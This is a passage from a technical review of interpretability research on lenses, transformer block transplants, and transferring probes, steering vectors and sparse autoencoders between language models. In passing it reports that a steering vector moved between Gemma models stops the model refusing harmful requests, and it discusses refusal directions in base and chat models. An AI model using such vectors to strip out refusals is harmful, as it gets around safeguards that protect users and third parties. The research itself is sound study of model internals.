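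A direction from a text-only model can also work. Murphy and Brostow computed Jacobian lens vectors for one such model, Llama-3.1-8B, and for the picture patches in Qwen3-VL-2B, which handles pictures and text. They used 1,446 words to fit a rotation from one set of vectors to the other, leaving out the words they planned to test. They then subtracted Llama's vector for "dog" from its vector for "elephant", rotated the result, and added it to the patches of a photograph of a dog. Qwen3-VL reported an elephant. In general, the reported object changed only in the part of the picture where they added the direction.

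The vectors for Qwen3-VL's patches come from tracing its word scores back through its language model, so the rotation may mostly match one language model's arrangement of words with another's. That would weaken the result as evidence that vision and language share a structure. Qwen3-VL had also trained on pictures paired with text, a related concern that Murphy and Brostow address by using image classifiers that had never processed text. They fitted a rotation on some of the class names and tested it on others. A language model's vector for a held-out class raised that class's score above those of almost all other classes. This is harder to explain without some shared structure, at least in how the two kinds of network separate their categories at the output.

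There is no comparable intervention for LatentLens, and a result from Gurnee and colleagues makes its labels harder to interpret. They split Claude's vectors for various concepts into a part made from a few Jacobian lens vectors and a remainder. The first part typically accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the vector's variance. When they asked Claude to think of an item in some category and then swapped in a different item using only this part, the new item reached the top five outputs in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they used the remainder. LatentLens compares whole vectors, so it can't separate the two parts. If the same is true of image tokens, most of what makes a token resemble a stored text vector may have little to do with what the model reports.

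The Jacobian lens has the opposite limitation, since it detects only effects on the model's choice of output words. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage whose next word should be an adjective. When they asked it to predict that word, it supplied an adjective, but "adjective" never appeared among the lens's top words for the passage. The label did appear when they asked Claude to name the part of speech. Claude must have used the grammatical information both times. Likewise, a language model could use information in an image token to count objects or compare distances even if the lens shows no word describing that information.

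It is also possible to train a model so that its labels fit. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, found that the logit lens often gave poor maps of where an object was in Qwen2.5-VL. They think information about each patch had spread from the image tokens to the text tokens. They therefore added a second objective to the model's training. For a picture of a cat, let P be the set of patches inside a box around the cat, Q the rest, and p(s) the probability that the logit lens gives to "cat" at patch s. The extra loss is

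−average over P of log p(s) − average over Q of log(1 − p(s)).

This rewards the model for assigning the label "cat" to the cat's patches and nowhere else. The maps became much sharper, and the model did better on tests of locating objects and avoiding descriptions of things that weren't there.

But the researchers applied this loss, and the lens, only at the last layer. In this type of language model, later words draw on what the image tokens contain as they enter each layer. The model doesn't use the last layer's output at an image position unless the answer comes immediately after it. Replacing "cat" with "spoon" in all the other image positions' output vectors would not change the answer. Any improvement in the model's behaviour must therefore have come from changes that the training made earlier in the network, where the logit lens is least reliable.

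## Transformer blocks moved within a network or into another one

A joined network usually keeps a familiar input or output. A vision encoder still takes in photographs, and a frozen language model still outputs text. But when a researcher moves a block from the middle of a network, different layers supply its input and use its output, so neither the source view nor the use view justifies keeping its old label. The block might still do its old job on unfamiliar input. Training the layers around it might have given it a new job. Or it might only mix numbers in a useful way, as many other blocks could.

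### A running sum

Blocks can tolerate a move partly because of how transformers pass information along. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026), which takes its framework from 2021 work by Elhage and colleagues, describes each word or image patch as having its own residual stream, a vector that runs through the whole network. A block adds to this vector in two steps. Attention brings in information from other words or patches, and then a small network called an MLP works on each vector separately. If h is the vector that reaches a block and f(h) is what the block computes, the next block receives

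h′ = h + f(h).

In a network without the residual sum h + f(h), the next layer would receive only f(h). Removing a layer would then give the following one numbers in a format it had never received in training. In a transformer, removing a block removes one term from the sum and changes the later terms somewhat, but the rest of the vector remains. Each block's output also stays available to all later blocks, which favors a similar format from block to block during training.

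Suppose the vector starts as (1, 0, 0). Block P adds the first number to the second, then block Q adds the second to the third.

| Change | Final vector |
|---|---|
| None | (1, 1, 1) |
| Skip P | (1, 0, 0) |
| Swap P and Q | (1, 1, 0) |
| Replace Q with another P | (1, 2, 0) |

After the swap, P still works because the number it needs was there from the start. Q runs too early, so it adds nothing. Running P twice causes a different problem, because it leaves a 2 where later blocks have only ever received a 1.

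### Skipping, reordering and repeating layers

In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) made changes like these, without retraining, to Llama2-7B, a language model with 32 blocks, which they call layers. Skipping one of the first layers was catastrophic, but the model still worked fairly well without one of the middle layers. They then altered longer and longer stretches of the middle.

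| Treatment of the middle layers | Effect on average test scores |
|---|---|
| Skip them | gradual decline |
| Run them in reverse order | smaller decline than skipping |
| Run them in random order | smaller decline than reversing |
| Run them side by side and average the results | between skipping and reversing |
| Do the same three times in a row | smallest decline |
| Replace them all with copies of the centre layer | rapid fall to the level of guessing |

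Skipping layers is a control for reordering them, because if a middle layer were useful only in its original position, running it elsewhere should be no better than leaving it out. The copies of the centre layer are a second control, because they would have worked if all middle layers performed the same generic operation. The results suggest that a moved layer keeps at least part of its old function. But reordered layers might instead help only by keeping the vector close to its normal length when it reaches the final layers. Adding random vectors of the right length in place of the skipped updates would test this.

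Sun and colleagues also found that the vectors at different middle layers point in similar directions, which they take as evidence of a shared format. This is weaker evidence than the test scores, because each vector is a running sum that includes the earlier ones. But it helps explain why the copies did so badly, since repeating one layer pushed the vectors away from their usual directions, much as the second P did in the example.

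Reordering did the most harm in mathematics and reasoning tests. When the researchers ran some layers side by side, the model set up a shopping problem correctly but gave 142 as the product of 42 and 3. Like block Q, a layer that does arithmetic may need a result that another layer hasn't yet produced. A residual stream doesn't guarantee that a model will tolerate reordering, since performance fell more in Pythia-6.9B, another transformer. Sun and colleagues only hypothesize that the stream explains the tolerance, and they suggest repeating the tests on networks without one.

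### Sending a late vector back to an earlier layer

To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a language model has to get from the song to John Lennon and from Lennon to Yoko Ono. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for these two steps inside six models. They used a method from *Patchscopes* (2024) that inserts a vector from one prompt into another and lets the model describe it. "John Lennon" usually became readable in the early layers, at the word "Imagine", and "Yoko Ono" in later layers, at the last word. They suspected that models sometimes fail because they complete the first step too late, when the remaining layers no longer contain the facts needed for the second.

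Back-patching records a vector at a late layer, runs the same prompt again, and puts the vector in the same position at an earlier layer. The layers in between then process it a second time. In tests on questions that a model got wrong even though it could answer each step separately, at least one patch produced the right answer in up to 66 per cent of cases.

The 66 per cent figure depends on choosing the best layers for each question, and a model with 32 layers has 496 pairs of an earlier and a later layer. The natural control is an equally large search using late vectors from unrelated questions. If those patches worked as often, back-patching would be succeeding only because it tries many disruptions until one happens to produce the right answer. The evidence on timing is also mixed. In four of the six models, Lennon (or the equivalent) became readable later, on average, when the model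 answered incorrectly, but in the other two it became readable earlier.

Running layers twice can help, even though Llama2 did very badly with copies of its centre layer, and the model also did worse than the original when Sun and colleagues repeated layers two or three times. They used the same repetition for every input, while Biran and colleagues counted a success if any of many patches worked on a particular question.

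*Patchscopes* reports that, in a small test with 46 questions, inserting a vector worked best at layers 6 to 16, and usually worked better when the insertion layer was no later than the layer the vector came from. This fits the idea that the earlier layers look up facts. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, agree that shallow layers recall facts but dispute that models work through the steps of a question in order. They used questions with up to four steps. In Llama 3 8B, the final answer to a four-step question first became readable at layer 4.2 on average, earlier than the result of the first step, which became readable at layer 5.6. They found no such reversal in two-step questions, the kind Biran and colleagues studied, and they warn that readings from shallow layers can be noisy.

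Liu and colleagues think that shallow layers recall many related facts at once, that deeper layers then select among them, and that back-patching makes up for weak recall in the shallow layers. On either account, the shallow layers still look up facts, but they start from a vector that already contains results from deeper layers.

### A text model given pixels and proteins

All these experiments gave language models text. In *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*, Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) tested a language model's blocks on other kinds of input. They froze all the attention and MLP weights in GPT-2, a language model with 12 blocks. They trained a new input layer, a new output layer, the vectors that mark each item's position, and the layer norms, which rescale the numbers inside each block. These trained parts typically made up less than 0.1 per cent of the network.

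In the table, "matched random" means the frozen weights were random but had the same average and spread as GPT-2's in each layer. The last column shows results for transformers trained entirely on the task. Some of these transformers were smaller, and some of the results come from other studies.

| Task | Frozen GPT-2 | Frozen random | Frozen matched random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
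| Recall a string of bits from a partly hidden copy | 100% | 75.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Compare two strings bit by bit (XOR) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ListOps: work out nested operations such as "maximum" | 38.4% | 34.3% | 37.4% | 38% |
| MNIST digits | 98.0% | 91.7% | 97.2% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs in patches | 68.2% | 61.7% | 56.5% | 70.3% |
| CIFAR-10 in grey, one pixel at a time | 38.6% | 36.1% | 33.1% | 42% |
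| Type of fold in a protein | 12.7% | 9.3% | 11.0% | 9% |

Unlike some of the stitching adapters, the trained parts couldn't have solved these tasks alone. The input layer handles one patch or pixel at a time, and the output layer receives only the vector at the last position, so the frozen attention had to combine information from different parts of the input. Even random attention did this quite well, so much of the performance came from a generic transformation. GPT-2's weights did better, but random weights matched to them in size recovered all of the advantage on bit recall, most of it on ListOps and MNIST, and half on proteins. On these tasks, a good part of the apparent benefit of learning language may have come from the size of the weights. Size can't explain everything, though, because the matched weights did worse than ordinary random ones on photographs.

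The claim that a frozen text model could match full training attracted the most attention. *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug* (Rothermel, Li and colleagues, 2021) showed that this depended on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Lu and colleagues had used a rate of 0.001 for nearly every task. Rothermel and colleagues tried rates from 0.000001 to 0.01 and chose the best for each network and task. They also fixed the ListOps code, which had cut off long questions and dropped closing brackets.

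| Network | ListOps | MNIST | CIFAR-10 patches | CIFAR-10 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, random | 38.9% | 98.0% | 61.8% | 44.2% |
| Frozen, trained on text | 46.1% | 98.5% | 66.3% | 54.7% |
| Fully trained from random weights | 57.6% | 98.7% | 77.8% | 62.0% |
| Fully trained from text weights | 56.3% | 99.0% | 77.7% | 67.8% |

Full training now outperformed freezing on all four tasks. But frozen blocks trained on text still did better than random ones, by 0.5 points on MNIST (down from 6.3) and by 10.5 on single pixels (up from 2.5). Rothermel and colleagues therefore refuted the claim about freezing, but not the claim that something in the text weights is useful for other data.

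In the bit-recall task, GPT-2's frozen attention focused on whichever string most resembled the partly hidden copy. Finding an earlier item that resembles the current one is also useful in text, so this seems to be an old operation applied to new material, as Makin and Krakauer suggested for the ferrets' auditory cortex. Lu and colleagues found no such readable pattern in the image tasks.

### A language-model block in an image classifier

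In *Frozen Transformers in Language Models Are Effective Visual Encoder Layers*, Pang, Xie and colleagues (2023) placed the last block of LLaMA-7B after the blocks of an image transformer, with a linear layer on each side. They trained everything except the LLaMA block. They also removed the block's position information and the rule that a word can draw only on earlier words, so the block didn't compute exactly what it had in LLaMA, even though its weights were frozen.

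On ImageNet, accuracy rose from 80.1 to 80.7 per cent for a small image transformer and from 80.6 to 81.7 per cent for a larger one. Most results for video, three-dimensional shapes and questions about pictures also improved a little. Pang and colleagues think the block picks out the informative patches and amplifies them. With the block in place, the most strongly activated patches matched the outlines of objects better.

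This explanation has two problems. First, the match with object outlines also improved in the linear layer before the LLaMA block, where the block couldn't yet have filtered anything. Second, the classifier computes its answer from a separate summary vector, not from the final patch vectors. Pang and colleagues argue that the summary vector benefits indirectly, but their equation for this is exact only if the layers involved are linear.

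They checked whether the two extra linear layers explained the gain. With a simple nonlinear step in place of the LLaMA block, the small network reached 80.4 per cent, keeping half of the improvement. A LLaMA block with random starting weights gave 76.9 per cent, but they trained that block with the rest of the network, so the comparison mixes the effect of language training with the difficulty of training a large block. To separate the block's function in LLaMA from generic mixing, the random block would have to stay frozen, as in Lu and colleagues' experiment.

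Bai, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Frozen Language Models are Gradient Coherence Rectifiers in Vision Transformers*, propose that the block mainly helps the rest of the network to train. Each training picture gives a gradient, which indicates how to change each weight. For a single weight with gradient g, they measure agreement between pictures as

(average of g)² / (variance of g).

The ratio is the squared average gradient divided by the variance of the gradients across pictures. If three pictures give gradients of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, the ratio is 37.5. If they give −1, 1 and 3, the average is the same but the ratio is only 0.375, and the training step depends mostly on which pictures are in the batch. Adding the LLaMA block raised this ratio in the image transformer's own layers, especially those just before the block.

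If the block helps only with training, it should be removable afterwards. Bai and colleagues trained the image transformer to answer both directly and through the LLaMA block, then discarded the block. Their results are in the third column, next to Pang and colleagues' results with the block still in place.

| Task and network | No block | Block removed after training | Block kept |
|---|---|---|---|
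| ImageNet, small | 80.1% | 80.3% | 80.7% |
| ImageNet, larger | 80.6% | 80.9% | 81.7% |
| Video actions, small | 64.7% | 64.6% | 65.9% |
| Video actions, larger | 65.0% | 65.9% | 66.0% |

Help with training seems to account for anywhere from none to most of the gain, depending on the case. Because the two training methods differ, the rest of the gain doesn't cleanly measure what the block contributes when it runs. The improvement in the third column might also come from having a second route to the answer, regardless of what that route contains. A second route through a frozen random block would test that.

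*LM4LV* (2024) gives better evidence that a language-model block can usefully process images at inference. In one experiment, the researchers put a frozen LLaMA 2 layer between two linear layers and trained only the linear layers to remove noise from pictures. This consistently worked better than an MLP. No image encoder was being trained, so the benefit couldn't have come from giving one more consistent gradients. The eighth layer worked best, and deeper ones gradually did worse. But the comparison with an MLP doesn't show that the layer's language training helped, because Lu and colleagues' results suggest that a frozen random transformer layer might do fairly well too.

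## Features carried from one language model to another

Researchers can often say what a single direction in a language model's activations does, whereas a transformer block is hard to label even before anyone moves it. For example, a direction may distinguish French text from English, and adding it to the activations may make the model write in French. If a researcher maps that direction into a second model's activations, it may still distinguish the two languages but have no effect on what that model writes.

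In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) moved features between smaller and larger models within the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma-2 families. For each pair, they picked one layer in each model and trained two affine maps between the residual streams at those layers, one in each direction. They then used the maps to transfer probes, steering vectors (directions added to activations to change the output) and whole sparse autoencoders.

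### Training the maps

Let a be the smaller model's activation vector for some token and b the larger model's vector for the same token, both written as rows. The map up is U(a) = aP + p and the map down is D(b) = bQ + q, where P and Q are matrices. Training minimises the average over tokens of

‖U(a) − b‖² + ‖D(b) − a‖² + α‖D(U(a)) − a‖² + α‖U(D(b)) − b‖².

The first two terms are direct matching, as with the image classifiers. The last two train the maps to undo each other. Chen and colleagues set α to 1, trained on ordinary web text, and left the models' next-word predictions out of the objective.

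They then tested the joined models. The table gives the next-token prediction loss (lower is better) and its increase over the loss of the model that supplies the last layers. In the final column, the larger model's activations are mapped into the smaller model's space and back, and the larger model's remaining layers then process the result.

| Pair | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller feeds larger | Larger feeds smaller | Larger, down and back up |
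|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 (+27%) | 4.21 (+17%) | 3.29 (+4.7%) |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 (+11%) | 3.35 (+9.1%) | 2.81 (+1.4%) |
| Gemma-2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 (+39%) | 2.73 (+8.3%) | 2.66 (+13%) |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the smaller model limits the result. This fits GPT-2 very well, since small feeding into medium scores 3.08, almost exactly what small scores alone. A smaller model could impose such a limit in two ways. Its early layers may not have computed information that the larger model's early layers would have, and no map can add it afterwards. Its activations also contain fewer numbers (2,304 in Gemma-2 2B and 3,584 in the 9B model), so the output of the map from 2B to 9B can vary in at most 2,304 directions.

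The final column helps to separate these explanations by showing the effect of forcing the larger model's own activations through the narrower space. For GPT-2, this degrades performance by only 1.4 per cent, so width accounts for little of the 11 per cent degradation. For Gemma, it degrades performance by 13 per cent, a third of the total.

For Gemma, though, some of the loss must come from the join itself and not just from the smaller model, perhaps because the two models' activations aren't related linearly. The joined network scores 3.28, much worse than the 2B model's own 2.52, and the Pythia pair shows the same pattern. Going from 9B to 2B works better, probably because the 2B model's last layers need only what a 2B model would have computed, and most of that is easy to extract from the larger model.

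### Moving an autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large set. It computes

f(x) = σ(xE + e), then x̂ = f(x)W + w,

where σ sets most of the features to zero and x̂ should be close to x. A feature fires when its entry in f(x) is above zero. Each feature has one direction for detecting it (a column of E) and another for writing it back (a row of W).

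To use the smaller model's autoencoder in the larger model, Chen and colleagues bring the larger model's vector down, apply the autoencoder, and take the result back up:

U(SAE(D(b))) = [σ((bQ + q)E + e)W + w]P + p
= σ(b(QE) + (qE + e))(WP) + (wP + p).

The last line is an autoencoder for the larger model, with weights QE and WP and constants qE + e and wP + p. So the transfer requires no further training, and every feature keeps its place in the list and any label a researcher gave it.

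The moved autoencoders reconstructed activations much less accurately than the originals. In GPT-2 small, the original left 11 per cent of the variance in the activations unexplained, and its moved version left 39 per cent in GPT-2 medium. For Gemma, the figure rose from 21 to 42 per cent. The difference in width is again partly responsible, since the moved features can detect and write only within part of the larger space. The moved weights were more useful as a starting point for further training. In the larger Pythia model, training from them reached about 90 per cent explained variance with 30 to 50 per cent less computation than training from scratch. But further training changes the features, so a researcher would have to check the old labels again.

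### Reading a feature and writing it

The formula for the moved autoencoder uses Q, from the map down, to transform the detecting directions and P, from the map up, to transform the writing directions. Likewise, a probe is transformed with Q and a steering vector with P, even if they started as the same direction.

Suppose the larger model stores the same two numbers as the smaller one but with the second ten times as big, so that (a₁, a₂) becomes (a₁, 10a₂). A probe with weights (1, 1) adds the two numbers, and it needs weights (1, 0.1) to get the same score in the larger model. A steering vector (1, 1) raises both numbers by one, and it has to become (1, 10) to have the same effect in the larger model. The probe and the steering vector had the same direction in the smaller model, but the cosine between them in the larger model is only 0.2, even though the models correspond perfectly and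 the maps are exact.

We can therefore test in three ways whether a moved feature still means the same thing in the receiver, the model it moves into.

| Test | Route through the maps | What a pass depends on |
|---|---|---|
| It fires on the same inputs | from the receiver back to the original model | what the receiver's activations contain |
| It supports the same classification | from the receiver back to the original model | what they contain in a form the classifier can use |
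| It has the same effect when added | from the original model into the receiver | how the receiver's later layers respond |

Deleting all the receiver's later layers would not change the results of the first two tests, so these are input tests, and only the third is an intervention test.

### Probes that transfer and languages that don't

Chen and colleagues moved probes from the smaller Pythia model to the larger one and tried them on eight classification tasks. Without retraining, a probe trained on the smaller model's full activation vectors did about as well as one trained on the larger model. Probes built from 1 to 50 autoencoder features did much better than chance on most tasks without retraining, but they did badly at classifying programming code and languages. When the researchers retrained only the classifier on top of the same moved features, accuracy came close to that of the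 larger model's own features. So the moved features still contained the information needed to classify code and languages, but they must have fired differently enough to make the old classifier inaccurate. The first two tests can therefore disagree if the second allows retraining.

The researchers used Gemma for steering. They took the average activation on text in one of 20 European languages, subtracted the average on English text, and moved the resulting vector between the two models. Then they gave the receiving model 163 English prompts that didn't ask for another language. The table shows the percentage of responses in the target language for 8 of the 20 languages.

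| Language | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 85 | 83 | 81 | 79 |
| Spanish | 80 | 69 | 74 | 69 |
| Swedish | 79 | 31 | 69 | 48 |
| Greek | 87 | 4 | 85 | 48 |
| Czech | 55 | 0 | 42 | 2 |
| Latvian | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| French | 9 | 69 | 83 | 77 |
| Dutch | 9 | 53 | 67 | 64 |

Steering transferred better for languages that are more common in web text, as we should expect from how the maps are trained. They minimise squared error on mostly English text, so a direction that matters only in Czech contributes almost nothing to the loss, and training does little to correct errors in it. If so, the failures come from the maps and don't show that the two models represent Czech differently. Training the maps on text in all 20 languages would test this. Rarity doesn't explain everything, however. Both maps were trained on the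 same web text, but Greek steering worked 48 per cent of the time going down and 4 per cent going up.

French is also unusual because the vector moved from the 2B model worked 69 per cent of the time in the 9B model, while the 9B model's own French vector worked only 9 per cent of the time. A receiver's own vector therefore isn't always a good standard for judging transfer. The measure that Chen and colleagues plot caps the ratio of the two success rates at 1, so it can't show when a moved vector does better than the receiver's own. Averages don't show this either. Over all 20 languages, the 9B model's own vectors succeeded 32 per cent of the time and the moved ones 22 per cent, but hardly any single language had rates close to these.

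Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well than vectors for languages. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because they computed those vectors right after the special markers that structure a chat, and the maps had not been trained on these markers.

### Structural, semantic and functional features

To find out which features carry over, Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite sentences, keeping the grammar the same but completely changing the subject matter. They called a feature structural if it fired on every version of a sentence, as a feature for the last comma in a list would, and semantic if it fired on only some. For each feature, they then multiplied its activation at each token by how strongly its writing direction favours the actual next word. The feature's score was the correlation of these products between the two models.

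Structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features tended to transfer either very well or hardly at all. The researchers suggest that a larger model may use its extra dimensions for increasingly specific meanings, while its grammar stays much like the smaller model's. They also note that structural features fire more often, which makes the maps more likely to preserve them, so the difference could again come from the maps.

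Because the score multiplies activation by effect, a low value could mean that a feature fired on the wrong tokens or that it made the wrong words more likely. The score also counts only the feature's direct effect on the output, as the logit lens does, and misses effects through later layers.

Two other kinds of feature work mainly through those layers. Entropy features are large but write mostly in directions nearly orthogonal to the output vectors, and earlier research linked them to how confident a model's predictions are. Two such features from GPT-2 small kept their large size and this near-orthogonality in GPT-2 medium, but this doesn't show whether they still change the model's confidence.

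The other kind acts on attention heads. A head with nothing to contribute often puts its attention on the first token, which effectively switches it off. Chen and colleagues found a feature in GPT-2 small that switches a head off this way. They moved it to GPT-2 medium and removed its contribution from the input to various heads, on tokens where the original feature fires. One head then put less attention on the first token, so the feature had been switching that head off, as it did in GPT-2 small. The feature switched another head on instead.

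This is the clearest example in their results of a feature that fires where it should but has a different effect. It also shows that a feature may have more than one effect, since "switches heads off" describes what this one does to the first head but not to the second. Moving the feature may not have caused the difference, because GPT-2 small also has many heads and the original could have had mixed effects from the start.

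### Between families of models

Chen and colleagues tested moved probes on Pythia and GPT-2 and steering on Gemma, so their results don't show whether probes or steering vectors transfer better. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested both on the same model pairs. They fitted affine maps on neutral sentences between three models from different families, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, then moved probes and steering vectors for truthfulness and positive sentiment. To compare the steering vectors fairly, they set each one's strength so that all had the same side effect on unrelated text.

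The moved probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of the above-chance performance of the receiver's own probe. The moved steering vectors kept 44 to 93 per cent of the effect of the receiver's own vector, a smaller share than the probes kept in 11 of 12 cases. The gap is less certain than these figures suggest, because when the receiver's own probe is nearly perfect, a moved probe can lose a lot of its ability to separate the classes before its score falls much. On a scale that corrects for this, probes kept 65 to 79 per cent, a larger share than the steering vectors in 9 of 12 cases. Nine cases were inconclusive by the thresholds that Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance. The maps also fitted sentences about the two concepts less well than neutral ones, so some of the loss in steering may again come from errors in the maps.

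Their controls support the distinction between the two routes. When they moved probes into Gemma by the route meant for steering vectors, the probes kept at most 17 per cent of their above-chance performance. Even within a single model, the direction that best distinguished true answers from false ones had only 21 to 64 per cent as much steering effect as the difference between the averages for true and false answers. So when a moved feature passes a reading test but fails a steering test, the move did not necessarily cause the failure.

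In two cases, a sentiment vector moved into Gemma had about 70 per cent of the effect of Gemma's own vector, even though it pointed in an unrelated or slightly opposite direction (cosines of −0.02 and −0.17). Gemma's own vector was poor at distinguishing positive reviews from negative ones. Sadeghi and Becker think that most of its length has nothing to do with sentiment and that the moved vectors lack that part. Something similar might explain why a French vector moved into the 9B model worked better than the model's own.

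Other studies report more success with steering. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, also moved vectors between Gemma-2 2B and 9B. In both directions, a moved vector that stops a model refusing harmful requests worked as well as one computed in the receiving model. On a set of multiple-choice tasks, the 9B model's preferences under moved vectors correlated highly with its preferences under vectors computed in the 9B model itself. However, they added the map's constant term to every vector they moved. Since U(a + v) − U(a) = vP, the constant should not be included when mapping a change to the activations, and adding it gives all the moved vectors a shared part unrelated to the behaviour. Moving a vector of zeros in the same way would show how much effect that part has by itself. Bello and colleagues mention that Oozeer and colleagues, in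 concurrent work, got mixed or negative results from affine maps.

A map between models can be fitted to their output vectors for words instead of their activations. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) uses such a map to move steering vectors from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters into the 8-billion-parameter version. In most cases, the moved vectors had effects similar to the originals. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) compares emotion vectors in three models that handle pictures and text. The vectors in one model, Ministral-3, had cosines close to zero with the corresponding vectors in the other two. A map fitted on pictures of neutral faces raised the cosines to between 0.64 and 0.72 and made steering work in both directions. A map fitted on 3,000 ordinary photographs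 also restored steering, so the researchers didn't need pictures of emotions to find the correspondence.

### From a base model to its chat version

Developers usually train a language model on general text first and then train this base model further to follow instructions or hold a conversation. The two versions share a coordinate system, so researchers can move a feature between them without mapping it to new coordinates, but the rest of the network is different.

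Autoencoders trained on a base model mostly still work in its chat version. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that replacing activations with the reconstructions of an autoencoder trained on the base Gemma-2 2B added 0.863 to the loss in that model and 0.886 in the chat version. *Gemma Scope* (2024) found much the same with the 9B model and suggests that further training mostly adjusts how strongly the model uses its old features. In Dream-7B, a model that fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right, *DLM-Scope* (2026) found that autoencoders trained on the base model and those trained on the chat model performed almost identically in the chat model at every layer tested except the deepest.

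Important features can change even when the loss barely does. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared a base autoencoder with one trained further on chats. Both gave the chat model a similar loss, but the direction that controls refusals had a cosine similarity of 0.98 to the original after reconstruction by the chat autoencoder and 0.86 after reconstruction by the base one. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) used frozen base autoencoders to measure what fine-tuning changes, and found disrupted features for computer code even when the training had nothing to do with programming. Because good overall reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a particular feature is preserved, anyone who reads a chat model through a base autoencoder, as *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) does with GPT-4o, has to check the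 individual features they rely on.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, moved directions and activations between base models and their post-trained versions, mainly in the Llama and Mistral families, and tested the effects. A direction for truthfulness worked in both versions. Activations that carry a fact worked when moved from the base model to the post-trained one but often failed in reverse, which suggests that post-training adds new ways to encode facts while the model can still use the old ones. For refusal, the post-trained model's direction worked in the base model, but the base model's direction had little effect in the post-trained one. The researchers computed both refusal directions by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, so the base model's direction may distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones without being the direction the post-trained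 model uses to refuse.

Features can also be present but have no effect. In a model with 270 million parameters, *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) found more features specific to a single software tool in the base version than in the instruction-trained version, yet steering the base version towards a tool didn't work. The counts come from different autoencoders, so the comparison is rough.

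Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, found a direction in a model's activations whose effect depends on later training. They studied a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to write long chains of reasoning. This model often backtracks, meaning it stops with a word like "Wait" and tries another approach. They ran its solutions through both the reasoning model and the base model. For each model, they averaged the activations from shortly before the backtracking and subtracted the overall average. The two resulting vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Adding either vector to the reasoning model made it backtrack more, by about the same amount, but adding either to the base model did not make it backtrack.

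On the use view, the direction gained a new meaning when training changed what the model does with it. On the source view, its meaning may not have changed, but nobody knows what that meaning is. Ward and colleagues found that the direction is active across much of the text, sometimes without backtracking, and that the model sometimes backtracks when the direction is absent. The direction therefore passes the steering test for "backtracking" in one model but is a poor detector of it. Ward and colleagues suspect that it represents something more abstract and is one of several signals the reasoning model combines to determine when to backtrack.

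## Labelling a component by its inputs, by its effects, or by asking a model

Ward and colleagues found a backtracking direction that was a poor detector of backtracking even in the reasoning model. A component's inputs and effects can therefore suggest different labels even when it hasn't been moved. Some researchers now ask a second language model what an activation means, but then they have to find out whether the answer comes from the activation or from the second model.

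### Grouping neurons by their inputs or by their effects

In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) looked for groups of neurons that do the same job. They trained 270 small networks to recognise MNIST's handwritten digits and kept the 249 that classified at least 80 per cent of test images correctly. To form the groups, they tried four measures of how similar two neurons are.

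| Measure | Two neurons count as similar if | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance | their activity rises and falls together across images | inputs |
| Input sensitivity | the same small changes to the pixels affect both | inputs |
| Output sensitivity | small changes to either one shift the ten output scores in the same way | effects |
| Loss Hessian | the effect of one on the loss depends on the activity of the other | effects |

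For output sensitivity, the similarity of neurons i and j is

|average over images of Σ_c (∂y_c/∂h_i)(∂y_c/∂h_j)|,

where h_i is the activity of neuron i and y_c is the score for digit c. The researchers used each measure with and without adjusting for the size of the neurons' values, which made eight in all.

Suppose neuron A is active for sevens with a bar through the stem, neuron B is active for sevens without one, and both raise the score for "seven". Neuron C is also active for barred sevens, but it lowers the score for "one". A gets the same label as B if we label neurons by their effects, but the same label as C if we label them by their inputs.

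Lange and colleagues found that the input measures usually gave similar groups to one another, as did the effect measures, but that there was little agreement between the two kinds. They had expected all the measures to give broadly consistent groups. They compared the groups using a score that is close to 0 when two groupings are unrelated and close to 1 when one predicts the other.

The same mismatch between input and effect measures appeared in 500 untrained networks, where it was slightly stronger. Training therefore didn't create the mismatch, and reduced it only a little in these networks. The input measures agreed with each other only after training. Much of the agreement among effect measures was already present in the untrained networks, so the groups they produce may partly reflect how the networks are built rather than what they learned. The networks were also tiny, and the method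 groups neurons without labelling them.

### Writing labels from inputs and from effects

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, whose input and intervention tests appeared earlier, compares several labelling methods. A language model, GPT-4o mini, writes the label in each method, but from different evidence.

- **Activating texts:** the passages on which the feature is most active.
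- **Vocabulary projection:** the words to which the logit lens gives the highest and lowest scores for the feature's vector.
- **Token change:** the words whose scores change most when the researchers clamp the feature to a high value while the model processes 32 random passages.

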